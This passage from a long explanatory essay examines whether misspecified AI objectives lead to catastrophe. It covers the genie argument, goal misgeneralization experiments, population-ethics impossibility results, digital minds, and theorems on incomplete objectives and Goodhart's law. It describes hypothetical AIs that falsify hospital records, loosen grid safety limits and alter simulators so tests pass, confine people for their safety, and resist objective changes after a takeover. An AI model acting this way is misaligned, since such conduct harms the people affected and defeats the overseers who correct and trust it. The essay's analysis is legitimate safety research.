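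Loosemore treats the programmers' protest as evidence of an error, but it is hard to say what the nanny has got wrong. It correctly believes that the drip will raise the level of pleasure and that the programmers hate the idea. It learns nothing new from their protest, and its goal gives their opinion no weight. But if the programmers had built it to treat its goal as a fallible guess at what they wanted, their protest would be evidence that should change its mind. Loosemore's conclusion follows for an AI built that way, but he gives no reason why every AI would have to be built that way.

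In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Pinker argues that an intelligent machine need not want power, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". The same premise supports the reply that such a machine need not want what its designers wanted.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the best-known argument that designers can't just tell the machine to do what they mean in 2013, with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. Programmers have to build a goal into an early version of the AI, before it is clever enough to work out what they mean. If they tell it to adopt better values once it understands them, they still have to describe "better values" to a machine that doesn't yet understand. By the time it does, it will already have a goal, and it will judge any proposed change to that goal by whether the change would serve the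 goal it has.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Hibbard in 2006. He wrote that the machine is the code and has nobody else inside to read it, although people imagine the machine looking over the code they hand it and giving it back if the instructions look silly.

The reply shows that an AI could understand people and still harm them, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of Bostrom's scenarios, because it is hard to decide how far-fetched a possibility must be before anyone can dismiss it. Bensinger also assumes that designers will have to finalize the goal before any machine understands ordinary language well enough to help them.

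### What language models changed

That assumption turned out to be false. Large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text, could interpret everyday requests sensibly years before anyone thought they could take over the world. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concluded that MIRI's researchers should think the problem easier than they had. (He is the same Matthew Barnett who expects AI to drive down wages.)

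Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding human values and specifying them. A machine that understood people's values might still lie about them or say nothing. To specify those values, designers need a tool they can consult that reliably judges how good a described outcome is. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a tool. It usually gave reasonable answers to questions about right and wrong, and it mostly did what people intended rather than what they literally said. He expected future models to judge outcomes about as well as people do. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about anyone's values.

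Barnett also collected evidence that MIRI once expected specification to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares called Mickey Mouse's overflowing cauldron in *Fantasia* a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. A year earlier, he had written that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early.

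MIRI's side replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay about the burning building, saying he had never claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. The essay was about how complicated those values are, and therefore how much an AI's goals would have to include. Soares has said that most of the problem is getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all.

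Soares also doubted that good answers to ethical questions amount to a goal that is safe to maximise. Suppose designers used a language model to score plans, and a far more capable AI searched through billions of plans for the highest score. The model would give a very low score to a plan that openly involved locking everyone up. But the search might also find plans that scored well only because of a flaw in the model's judgement, and it would select them for their high scores. Barnett answers that it's unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since Yudkowsky's essay was about an ordinary person's judgements. But an ordinary person would also approve some terrible plans if a superintelligence had searched billions to find the ones most likely to appeal to her.

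Barnett is right about everyday cases. Nobody now expects a leading AI system to flood a building because someone asked it to fill a cauldron. It is still unclear whether the designers' scoring method would favor what they actually want if a system searched for high-scoring options much harder than any person could.

### Goals in plain language

AI companies now describe in ordinary prose how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its public Model Spec several times in 2025, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both documents tell the models to consider what people are trying to achieve as well as the literal words of a request, and both warn against paternalism. For example, a model may tell someone that rock climbing is dangerous, but it should accept that the decision is hers. Anthropic's constitution also forbids Claude from helping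 anyone disempower humanity.

These documents deal directly with the "keep people safe" case. They say that safety isn't the only thing that matters, and they largely leave the model to weigh each consideration instead of setting numerical weights. They also assume a different kind of system from Hibbard's. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers need only an AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves more room for error than needing one whose long-term goals people would be happy to see it pursue to the limit. If an assistant with no grand aims of its own misjudges how much its user values freedom, the user can overrule it.

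But the companies can't insert a document into a model as its objective. They use the text to produce and grade training examples, and training then adjusts billions of numbers in the model until its behaviour scores well. A model trained this way could recite the rule against paternalism and apply it in every test even if something else drove its behaviour. The older worry was that people would write down the wrong goal, but many researchers now worry more that people will write down a reasonable goal and the model will learn a different one.

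### Learning the wrong goal from the right examples

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky warns about this by retelling an old story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did perfectly on photographs it had never seen, but when the army tried it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken the pictures of tanks on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits that the story may not be true, but uses it to illustrate that many rules fit the same examples, and that the examples don't determine which rule a machine will learn.

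The coin experiment is a documented case of the same fault. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) ran it in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, the agent still dodged monsters and jumped gaps skilfully on its way to that end. Its skills carried over to the new levels, but its apparent goal was to reach the end rather than the coin. This is more worrying than a complete breakdown, because an agent that fell into the first pit would be useless but harmless. There is some encouragement in the finding that the agent did much better when a small share of the training levels had the coin in other places.

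More recently, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure computer code without mentioning the flaws. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, although none of the new examples mentioned slavery. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code no longer had this effect. The effect seems to have depended on what sort of assistant would write such code for such a user.

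This example fits less closely than the coin. Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, the model gave such answers only part of the time, and saying that AI should enslave people is very different from trying to do it. But the experiment suggests that narrow training can teach a model broad lessons, possibly ones nobody intended.

The same fault could lead towards captivity without anyone writing a bad instruction. Suppose that a company trained an assistant with examples in which it advised people against dangerous choices. In nearly all of them, the advice protected people and also left the decision to them. An assistant that had learned "help people to choose well" and one that had learned "keep people out of danger" would give almost the same answers, and the company might not be able to tell them apart. The difference would matter only once the system had the power to prevent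 a choice. (No experiment has produced this result. It is the coin problem with safety in place of the right-hand end of the level.)

### Which of the stories still apply?

The galaxy of smiley faces is out of date as a forecast, because developers don't wire a fixed smile detector into a machine and let it run. But companies still use a method close to Hibbard's plan of training a recogniser first and then using it to shape a more capable system. To train a chatbot, they often collect people's judgements of its answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use the predictions to reward the chatbot. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may find answers that the second model rates highly but people don't. This is the problem Yudkowsky raised in his objection, and on this small scale it is an ordinary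 engineering problem.

The electrodes are harder to take seriously, but the error that Hibbard found in 2012 could still happen. A system rewarded for people's satisfaction can earn more reward by giving them what they want or by changing what they want. It can do the second without touching anyone's brain. A companion app that gradually lowered a lonely user's expectations of other people might earn excellent ratings from her. This wouldn't be captivity, because she could still delete the app.

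Of the three goals, "keep people safe" is the most likely to produce captivity, and it could do so even if the AI understood it correctly. Governments have confined people for their own safety, sometimes with wide support, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic. If officials told a powerful AI to prevent deaths even if that meant taking away people's liberty, and meant it, a system designed to follow their intentions would carry out the order. Whether people regained their freedom would then depend on whether anyone could still withdraw the order.

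## Could an objective about human welfare lead to far too many people, or too few?

Even with a perfect measure of how well each person's life was going, designers would have to decide how to combine the measurements into a single score. This choice matters little for a doctor, whose work affects how well people live much more than how many people there are. But an AI that controlled births, deaths and resources would also determine the size of the population, and some harmless-looking ways of adding up welfare favour a vast population, while others favour a tiny one.

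Let a person's welfare be a number, where 0 means her life is neither good nor bad for her. A life above 0 is worth living, and a life below 0 is worse than no life. The table compares three imaginary worlds under four rules. The critical-level rule, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed, subtracts a fixed amount (here 10) from each person's welfare before adding up the results.

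| Rule | Comfortable world: 10 billion people at 80 | Crowded world: 1 trillion people at 1 | Small world: 1 billion people at 90 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 800 billion | 1,000 billion | 90 billion | Crowded |
| Average welfare | 80 | 1 | 90 | Small |
| Head count | 10 billion | 1,000 billion | 1 billion | Crowded |
| Critical level of 10 | 700 billion | −9,000 billion | 80 billion | Comfortable |

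The philosopher Derek Parfit called the total rule's verdict the Repugnant Conclusion. In his 1984 formulation, quoted in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg, 2019), any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life is worse than some much larger imaginable population whose lives are "barely worth living". *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) paraphrases Parfit's picture of such a life as work on an assembly line, a diet of potatoes and piped music. The total rule always leads to this conclusion because any positive amount of welfare per person, however small, adds up to more than 800 billion if there are enough people.

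A head count doesn't measure welfare, so an AI that maximised the number of living people would keep someone alive at a welfare level of −50 as readily as someone at 80.

An AI could raise average welfare by removing people as well as by helping them. If it averaged over everyone currently alive, it could raise the average by killing people with below-average welfare. If it averaged over everyone who ever lived, killing people wouldn't take them out of the calculation, but preventing the birth of anyone likely to be below average would still raise the average. Parfit also imagined a hell in which tyrants torture nearly everyone and promise to torture any new children slightly less. Under the average rule, people there ought to have children, since each child would raise the average.

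### Dividing a fixed budget

An AI might not have the resources for a trillion people. Suppose that it could only share out what the comfortable world already has. Measure each person's share, *r*, in units such that one unit makes a life just worth living, and let extra resources help less and less:

welfare = 20(√*r* − 1).

The 10 billion people at welfare 80 have 25 units each, or 250 billion units in all. (The formula is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true curve.)

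| Rule | Number of people | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 62.5 billion | 20 |
| Critical level of 10 | About 28 billion | 40 |
| Average welfare | As few as possible | As high as possible |
| Head count | As many as can survive | As low as survival allows |

With 62.5 billion people at welfare 20, total welfare is 1,250 billion, compared with 800 billion in the comfortable world. Adding more people would lower the total. At 200 billion people, for example, each person's welfare would be only about 2.4 and the total would fall to about 470 billion. So an AI with a total-welfare objective and a fixed budget would stop adding people well before life was reduced to Parfit's potatoes and piped music. It would still multiply the population by six and cut each person's welfare by three-quarters, which most people would call overpopulation.

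More resources wouldn't make anyone better off under the total rule. The best share is four units per person whatever the size of the budget, so if the AI doubled the budget, it would double the population and leave everyone's welfare at 20.

### Why no formula gets everything right

One repair is to give weight to both total and average welfare. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that a weighting that looks sensible for today's population can stop working when technology allows a much larger one. Suppose each point of average welfare counts for as much as 10 billion points of total welfare. The comfortable world then scores 1,600 billion and the crowded world only 1,010 billion. But a world of 10 trillion people at welfare 1 would score 10,010 billion.

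The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried making each extra person count for less. In one version, the first person has a weight of 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on, and the score is the sum of the weights multiplied by average welfare. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it can rank creating one life worse than nothing above creating two lives worth living, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. In his example, there is already one person with a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

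The critical-level rule has the same defect. With the level at 10, adding 100 people at 5 lowers the score by 500, while adding ten people at −20 lowers it by only 300. The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a formula that avoids both problems by giving the happiest person full weight and each successively less happy person slightly less. But if the second person's weight is 0.9, two people at 50 score 95, while a pair at 59.5 and 40 scores 95.5, despite being less equal and having less total welfare. Sider rejected his own formula because of results like this.

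These failures have a common cause, which a short argument with the same numbers shows. Adding 990 billion people at welfare 0.1 to the comfortable world, without affecting anyone already there, doesn't seem to make things worse, because the added people have lives worth living. Sharing welfare equally and raising the total from 899 billion to 1,000 billion then seems an improvement, and it produces the crowded world, with a trillion people at 1. Anyone who accepts both steps has accepted the Repugnant Conclusion.

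Many philosophers reject the first step. Parfit himself doubted it for cases where the added people are much worse off than everyone else. Arrhenius proved that rejecting it isn't enough. He assumes three weaker conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- If adding some people would be bad, adding a larger number who are even worse off is at least as bad.
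- Enough very happy lives can make up for one life slightly worse than nothing.

Any complete ranking of populations by welfare that meets these conditions implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or a preference for some unequal population over an equal one with the same number of people and higher average welfare. The proof assumes that a ranking avoids all three and then leads it round in a circle:

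1. Population A is a vast crowd with equal lives barely worth living. It must be at least as good as B, a smaller group of very happy people plus one person slightly below 0. Otherwise the ranking would favour adding one bad life over adding many good ones, or favour inequality with a lower average.
2. B must be at least as good as C, which replaces the unhappy person and some of the very happy ones with people whose lives are barely worth living.
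3. C must be at least as good as D, which has many more of these people, each slightly worse off.
4. D is the same size as A, and everyone in D is better off than anyone in A, so D must be better than A.

Steps 1 to 3 make A at least as good as D, and step 4 makes D better than A, which is impossible.

Later work has strengthened the result. Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker requirement, since some philosophers accept that conclusion. Arrhenius's theorems assume that a finite series of small steps connects any two levels of welfare, which someone who thinks the best lives are different in kind from the rest could deny. Thornley, in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, proves a similar result without this assumption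 by ranking uncertain prospects instead of populations. Real decisions involve such prospects.

If an AI trained on people's judgements turned them into one complete ranking, that ranking would still violate at least one of the conditions. Eckersley recommends building uncertainty into the objective instead, so that the AI sometimes treats two outcomes as incomparable or is only, say, 70 per cent confident that one is better. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link in the four-step circle, so an AI that spread its confidence over several rankings would have to give at least one link a 25 per cent chance or more of being wrong.

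Such an AI would have a reason to ask people before making drastic changes, or to do nothing. Eckersley conjectures, but doesn't prove, that it would also be less inclined to disempower them. Arrhenius is sceptical that two populations could be incomparable if only welfare matters. He finds incomparability much more plausible if something else, such as liberty, also matters and can't be weighed against welfare.

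The theorem implies that designers can't solve the problem by finding the right formula for welfare and letting an AI maximise it without limit. That doesn't mean a catastrophe will follow. An AI that chose only between similar populations might never encounter a case in which the conditions conflict, and nobody trains today's chatbots to rank every possible population.

### Objectives that leave too few people

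An AI could shrink the population even if its objective doesn't mention population. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of an AI told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. It gets rid of the people who produce the carbon dioxide or, if its designers forbid that, persuades people to have fewer children until nobody is left. Emissions equal the number of people multiplied by the average emissions per person, so they fall to zero if either number does.

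The second plan would need little persuasion. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives the 2025 fertility rate as 1.01 children per woman in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. If the whole world had Colombia's rate, each generation would be about half the size of the last, and 8 billion people would become about 8 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. It would also be hard to prove an AI was responsible, because birth rates are falling anyway. But an AI with a deadline of 2050 would gain very little this way, since most of the people who will produce emissions then are already alive. It would do better to build clean power stations, or to kill people if that were easier.

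An objective to minimise suffering has a similar defect, because a world with no people has no human suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart argued in 1958 that if morality were only about reducing suffering, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone painlessly would seem to be obliged to use it. Valuing happiness too removes the problem only if lives contain enough happiness to outweigh the suffering in them.

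Even the critical-level rule can rank extinction above a good outcome if its designers set the level too high to prevent crowding. With a level of 85, each of the 10 billion people in the comfortable world counts for −5, despite having a very good life, and the whole population scores −50 billion. An empty world scores 0, so the AI would rank it higher.

Another approach is to care only about people who already exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. An AI that followed this principle would have no reason to fill the world with new people. But *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that a strict version would give no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The AI would also have no reason to object if people stopped having children, as long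 as the last generation was content.

### Could there be too many biological people?

A population that grows by a fraction *g* each year takes ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*) years to multiply tenfold. That is about 116 years at 2 per cent a year and about 59 at 4 per cent. The world's population has rarely grown faster than 2 per cent a year, but Kenya's growth came close to 4 per cent around 1980, when women there had about eight children each. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) puts the world's current growth at 0.8 per cent. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 289 years.

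Demographers don't expect world population growth to continue indefinitely. The United Nations (2024) projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly by 2100. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN now gives an 80 per cent chance of a peak this century, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier.

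The peak could come much sooner. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), which Qazinform summarises, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that global fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 children per woman, just below the 2.20 they think is needed to keep the population stable. They admit that the difference is small enough that it could be measurement error. If current trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. According to BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*, the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, projects a larger population of 9.6 billion by 2050, although fertility is already at or below replacement level in 121 countries and territories.

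An AI whose objective favoured a larger population would therefore have to reverse a trend that governments have struggled to slow. It could do this by force, or perhaps with artificial wombs. Even then, the population would take about 120 years to reach a trillion at 4 per cent growth a year, and the AI would have to provide enough food for everyone.

Much longer lives would add people without any extra births, but the population could still level off if birth rates were low. Suppose that nobody died and women had about 1.5 children each, making each generation three-quarters the size of the one before. Today's 8.25 billion people would have about 6.2 billion children and 4.6 billion grandchildren. The total could never exceed 8.25/(1 − 0.75), or 33 billion, and that is an overestimate because many people have already had their children. With two children per woman, there would be no limit,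 since each generation would add another 8 billion. People who stayed fertile for centuries might well have more than 1.5 children, so even if nobody died, the size of the population would depend mainly on births.

### Minds that can be copied

Digital minds would not have to grow up. As Shulman and Bostrom put it, a human takes "nine months to produce a drooling baby", while a computer could immediately replace a deleted digital mind with a fully capable copy of the latest version. With enough hardware, a million digital minds that doubled in number every year would become about a trillion in 20 years. A human population growing at 2 per cent a year would take about 700 years to grow by the same factor.

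Cheap copying would also lower what each mind could earn. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that employers would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than it cost to run, which would push wages down until they only just covered hardware and electricity. The economist Thomas Malthus described the same trap in 1798, in which a growing population uses up any gain in output, but copying could cause it in years instead of generations. People couldn't live on such wages, and neither could older digital minds that used more electricity for the same work. Shulman and Bostrom expect pressure to delete those minds and give their hardware to newer ones, so there might be vast numbers of minds with short lives.

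Robin Hanson described such a society in most detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). His "ems", short for emulations, are working copies of particular human brains running on computers. He expects trillions of them, most earning little more than it costs to run them, in an economy that doubles in size about once a month. Biological people retire and live on their investments. The crowding comes from competition among employers and among ems who want to go on existing, not from an AI takeover or a misspecified objective.

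Governments might try to support people with a basic income, but digital minds could have an equal claim to it. A fund that paid £10,000 a year to each of 8 billion people could pay only about £99 each if 800 billion digital minds also qualified. If governments gave money to whoever would benefit most, they might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a person. In a democracy, the digital minds could also outvote everyone else and change the rules about property.

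Shulman and Bostrom think it would be fair to limit copying by digital minds, because people who could reproduce as easily would face similar limits. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they argue, governments would soon restrict it, for instance with quotas or by making parents pay a deposit large enough to support each child. Someone who made copies of herself to win an election might have to share one vote with them.

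Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which digital minds that benefit greatly from resources get 99.99 per cent of them and people get 0.01 per cent. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, people would together have 100 times as much as humanity has today. Someone who wanted to maximise total welfare would lose only about 0.01 per cent compared with giving digital minds everything. The agreement would be hard to keep once digital minds vastly outnumbered people. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, but acknowledge that it may be wrong to engineer someone's preferences to get their consent.

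### Would the copies count, and how many could there be?

If digital minds have no experiences, an AI that copied them endlessly would not be creating anyone, and a correct measure of welfare would score every copy at 0. The machines could still crowd people out, because they would use land and electricity. An AI that wrongly believed the copies were conscious could replace humanity with computers that felt nothing while recording an enormous rise in welfare.

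Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, how likely conscious computer systems are. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 65 per cent chance that someone will create one by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

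They also asked how long digital minds would take to match the combined capacity for welfare of a billion humans, and of a trillion, if a machine-learning system became the first digital mind by 2040. The median answers were five and ten years. A few participants expected much slower growth, which raised the averages to 89 and 498 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

One argument for fast growth in the survey assumes that a digital mind would need about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a trillion of them would need 10²⁷. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers today can perform about 10²¹, enough for a million such minds, so computing would have to grow a millionfold. The survey cites estimates that each year the computing used to train AI grows 4.6 times and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that combined rate, the gap would close in a little over five years.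 But companies can increase the computing for training partly by taking it from other uses, which wouldn't help run a trillion minds at once. And if each mind needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range, today's computers could run only about a thousand.

Energy, money and regulation could slow growth further. So could a lack of demand, since companies might have little use for conscious workers if unconscious software did the same job. Ten years therefore looks too short as a forecast, but most of these limits would only delay a large digital population. A law against copying could prevent one if every country enforced it.

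Another objection, from *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, is that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual who is exceptionally good at turning resources into well-being, but then count rapid reproduction as a way to become one. A billion ordinary minds may together have a strong claim to resources, even if none of them has a stronger claim than a person. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it doesn't affect the worry about crowding, which concerns the group.

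Digital minds could also be numerous and happy. They wouldn't need housing or farmland, and designers might be able to give them pleasure using few resources. A trillion of them might then live well on resources that would be too little to keep a far smaller number of humans out of poverty, so a world overpopulated with humans could still have room for more digital minds. Someone unsure how to compare the two groups has a reason to set aside some resources for each. Shulman and Bostrom favour this response to moral uncertainty, though they note that some ways of handling that uncertainty would give everything to the digital minds.

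### Does anyone predict it?

None of these writers predicts that an AI will fill the world with too many biological people. Parfit and Arrhenius invented crowded worlds to test moral theories, not as forecasts. Eckersley warns about what an objective would recommend, and Shulman and Bostrom describe what could follow if digital minds became cheap to copy.

Hanson's forecast depends on brain emulation arriving before other forms of human-level AI. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey also forecast numbers of digital minds, but only on the assumption that the first one appears by 2040. The survey didn't cover whether later digital minds would have enough to live on, and the experts disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall.

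## Can it be proved that an incomplete objective leads to catastrophe?

In the stories about captivity and crowding, an AI reaches its goal by sacrificing something the goal leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system will "often" set the variables its objective ignores to extreme values, so he allowed for exceptions. Other researchers have since tried to prove when this must happen and how bad the result must be.

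Suppose an AI divides 12 units of resources among people's safety, comfort and freedom. The true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of anything is worth less than the one before. An even split gives √4 + √4 + √4 = 6, the highest possible value. If the designers leave freedom out of the objective, the AI gets its highest score by giving 6 units to safety, 6 to comfort and none to freedom, and the true value falls to √6 + √6, or about 4.9.

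The AI might do some good before any catastrophe. The table shows its effects, starting from a world with plenty of freedom but little safety or comfort.

| Safety | Comfort | Freedom | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI's score rises with every row, but the true value peaks at the even split. Someone who saw only the first three rows would conclude that the objective was good. Taking the last unit of freedom does the most harm, because it lowers the true value by about 0.8 while adding only about 0.2 to the AI's score.

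The AI reduces freedom in this example because freedom uses resources that could go to safety or comfort. If freedom used none and didn't interfere with the other two, the AI would have no reason to reduce it. Freedom also can't fall below zero, so the AI's final choice is only 1.1 worse than the best possible world. A proof of catastrophe has to show why the loss would be much larger.

### Losses without a limit

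*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version of the example. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an AI can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI's objective rewards some attributes and omits at least one, and the AI keeps improving its score until it is as close as possible to the maximum.

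Their first theorem is that if the world ever stops changing, every attribute omitted from the objective will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would increase its score, so the AI would still be making changes.

That might be tolerable if the floor were high. Their second theorem sets out when the loss can be as large as anyone cares to name. It has two conditions:

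- For any level of value, the set of possible worlds at least that good is compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The first condition usually holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. If both conditions hold, any incomplete objective of this kind eventually makes people worse off than the chosen level, however low that level is. If the first condition fails, someone could construct an incomplete objective that doesn't have this effect.

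A lower floor can make an equally incomplete objective much more harmful. If we replace the square roots in the toy example with natural logarithms, which fall without limit as an amount approaches zero, the even split is worth 4.2. The AI's preferred division is worth 3.4 if it must leave people at least 1 unit of freedom, −1.0 if it must leave them at least a hundredth of a unit, and −10.2 if it must leave them at least a millionth.

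How bad the outcome is therefore depends on how far the things people care about can fall, which is an empirical question. Someone locked in a cell may have little freedom left to lose, but a person in pain could be in far worse pain. Laws, physical limits or other people might also keep an attribute well above its theoretical minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a system that recommends posts to a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they reward the system only for revenue and engagement. In a simulation, overall value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Overall value eventually drops no matter which two attributes the designers reward.

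### Changing the objective in time

One of two ways to escape the theorem is to build an AI that leaves the omitted attributes exactly as it found them, since any rise in its score is then a real improvement. In the original toy example, an AI that started with 6 units of safety, 2 of comfort and 4 of freedom, and couldn't change freedom, would even out safety and comfort and raise the true value from 5.9 to 6. But designers would have to protect many attributes that they hadn't managed to write down.

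The other is to keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that people can check on the AI at regular intervals and either give it a new objective or switch it off. This isn't enough if the AI may be wasteful, because it could destroy a great deal of freedom for a tiny gain in comfort before anyone reacted. In the worst case, people would do best to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the ones in its objective.

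People can then reward whatever an extra unit of resources would improve most, let the AI work for a while, and check again. In the first row of the table, extra resources would most improve safety and comfort, so people can start with an objective that omits freedom. By the third row, they should stop the AI and, if it has gone too far, add freedom to the objective. The model guarantees an improvement as long as the AI works slowly enough for people to keep up. If the AI also leaves omitted attributes alone, repeatedly revising the objective leads to the best possible world.

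All of this assumes that the AI lets people change its objective. An AI that had taken over wouldn't have to, and the second theorem would then apply fully. The theorem shows what people could lose under an incomplete objective that they can no longer change. It gives no reason to expect a takeover, so anyone who predicts catastrophe still has to argue that people will lose the ability to change the objective.

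### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a popular saying about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes recent mathematical work by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and two co-authors on when relying on a proxy is harmless and when it is dangerous.

A plan's score can be treated as its true value plus an error. An AI that searches through many plans for the highest score will choose one with an extreme value, an extreme error or both. The chosen plan will usually be good if true values can be extreme but errors can't. But if errors can be far more extreme than true values (in statistical terms, if they have a heavier tail), the plan's high score will usually come from an error.

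Suppose a hospital scores an AI's plans by how many patients its records list as recovered. Honest plans change the score by up to 10 points, and falsifying the records adds 100. A weak search finds a good honest plan, but a strong one finds the falsification. If the false records don't affect anyone's treatment, searching harder just stops helping, which Maier and colleagues call the weak version of Goodhart's law. In the strong version, searching harder does harm, for example if the AI falsifies the records by discharging people who are still ill.

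Maier and colleagues think the strong version is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are so complicated that errors could grow in many directions. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can calculate in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, which they could do by stopping training early or restricting model size.

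But if the tails can't be measured, nobody can show that the errors have the heavier ones. El-Mhamdi's proofs also cover only particular families of probability distributions. A developer who can't tell where the danger starts still has a reason to stop early, but that doesn't show that today's systems are near that point.

### How much would designers have to tell an AI?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much information a safe objective would have to contain. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than actions. For example, such an objective would reward an AI for curing cancer rather than for copying what doctors do. This lets designers ask for a cure without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the AI free to choose methods they would hate.

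Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best result anyone could expect from a robot that acts without any information about the world or about what people want. Such a robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best result anyone could expect from a superintelligent robot that knows the world well but pursues an arbitrary goal. This value is probably much lower, because the robot would rearrange everything to suit its goal. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold somewhere between the two.

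Under this definition, the danger comes from the AI's competence. In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a utility company uses an AI to maintain the software that runs an electricity grid, and rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent AI would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the limits that trigger them, and alter the simulator so the tests still pass. Its score would rise, but so would the chance of an enormous blackout. The company could forbid this trick once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list.

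Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain about people's preferences. Let *v* be the safety threshold, and let *b* be a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable AI could bring it about, averaged over all the worlds it might find itself in. The minimum, in bits, is

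(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*))].

The part in square brackets grows with the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The 1/*p* is there because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designers have to provide alternatives. Similarly, someone who sends a friend to a shop that has each item only one day in ten needs to list about ten things she would accept.

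Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The part in brackets is

0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33.

Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. That much information wouldn't guarantee safety, because the theorem gives only a minimum. But supplying 0.3 megabytes is no obstacle for a company that trains its models on terabytes of text, much of it about what people want.

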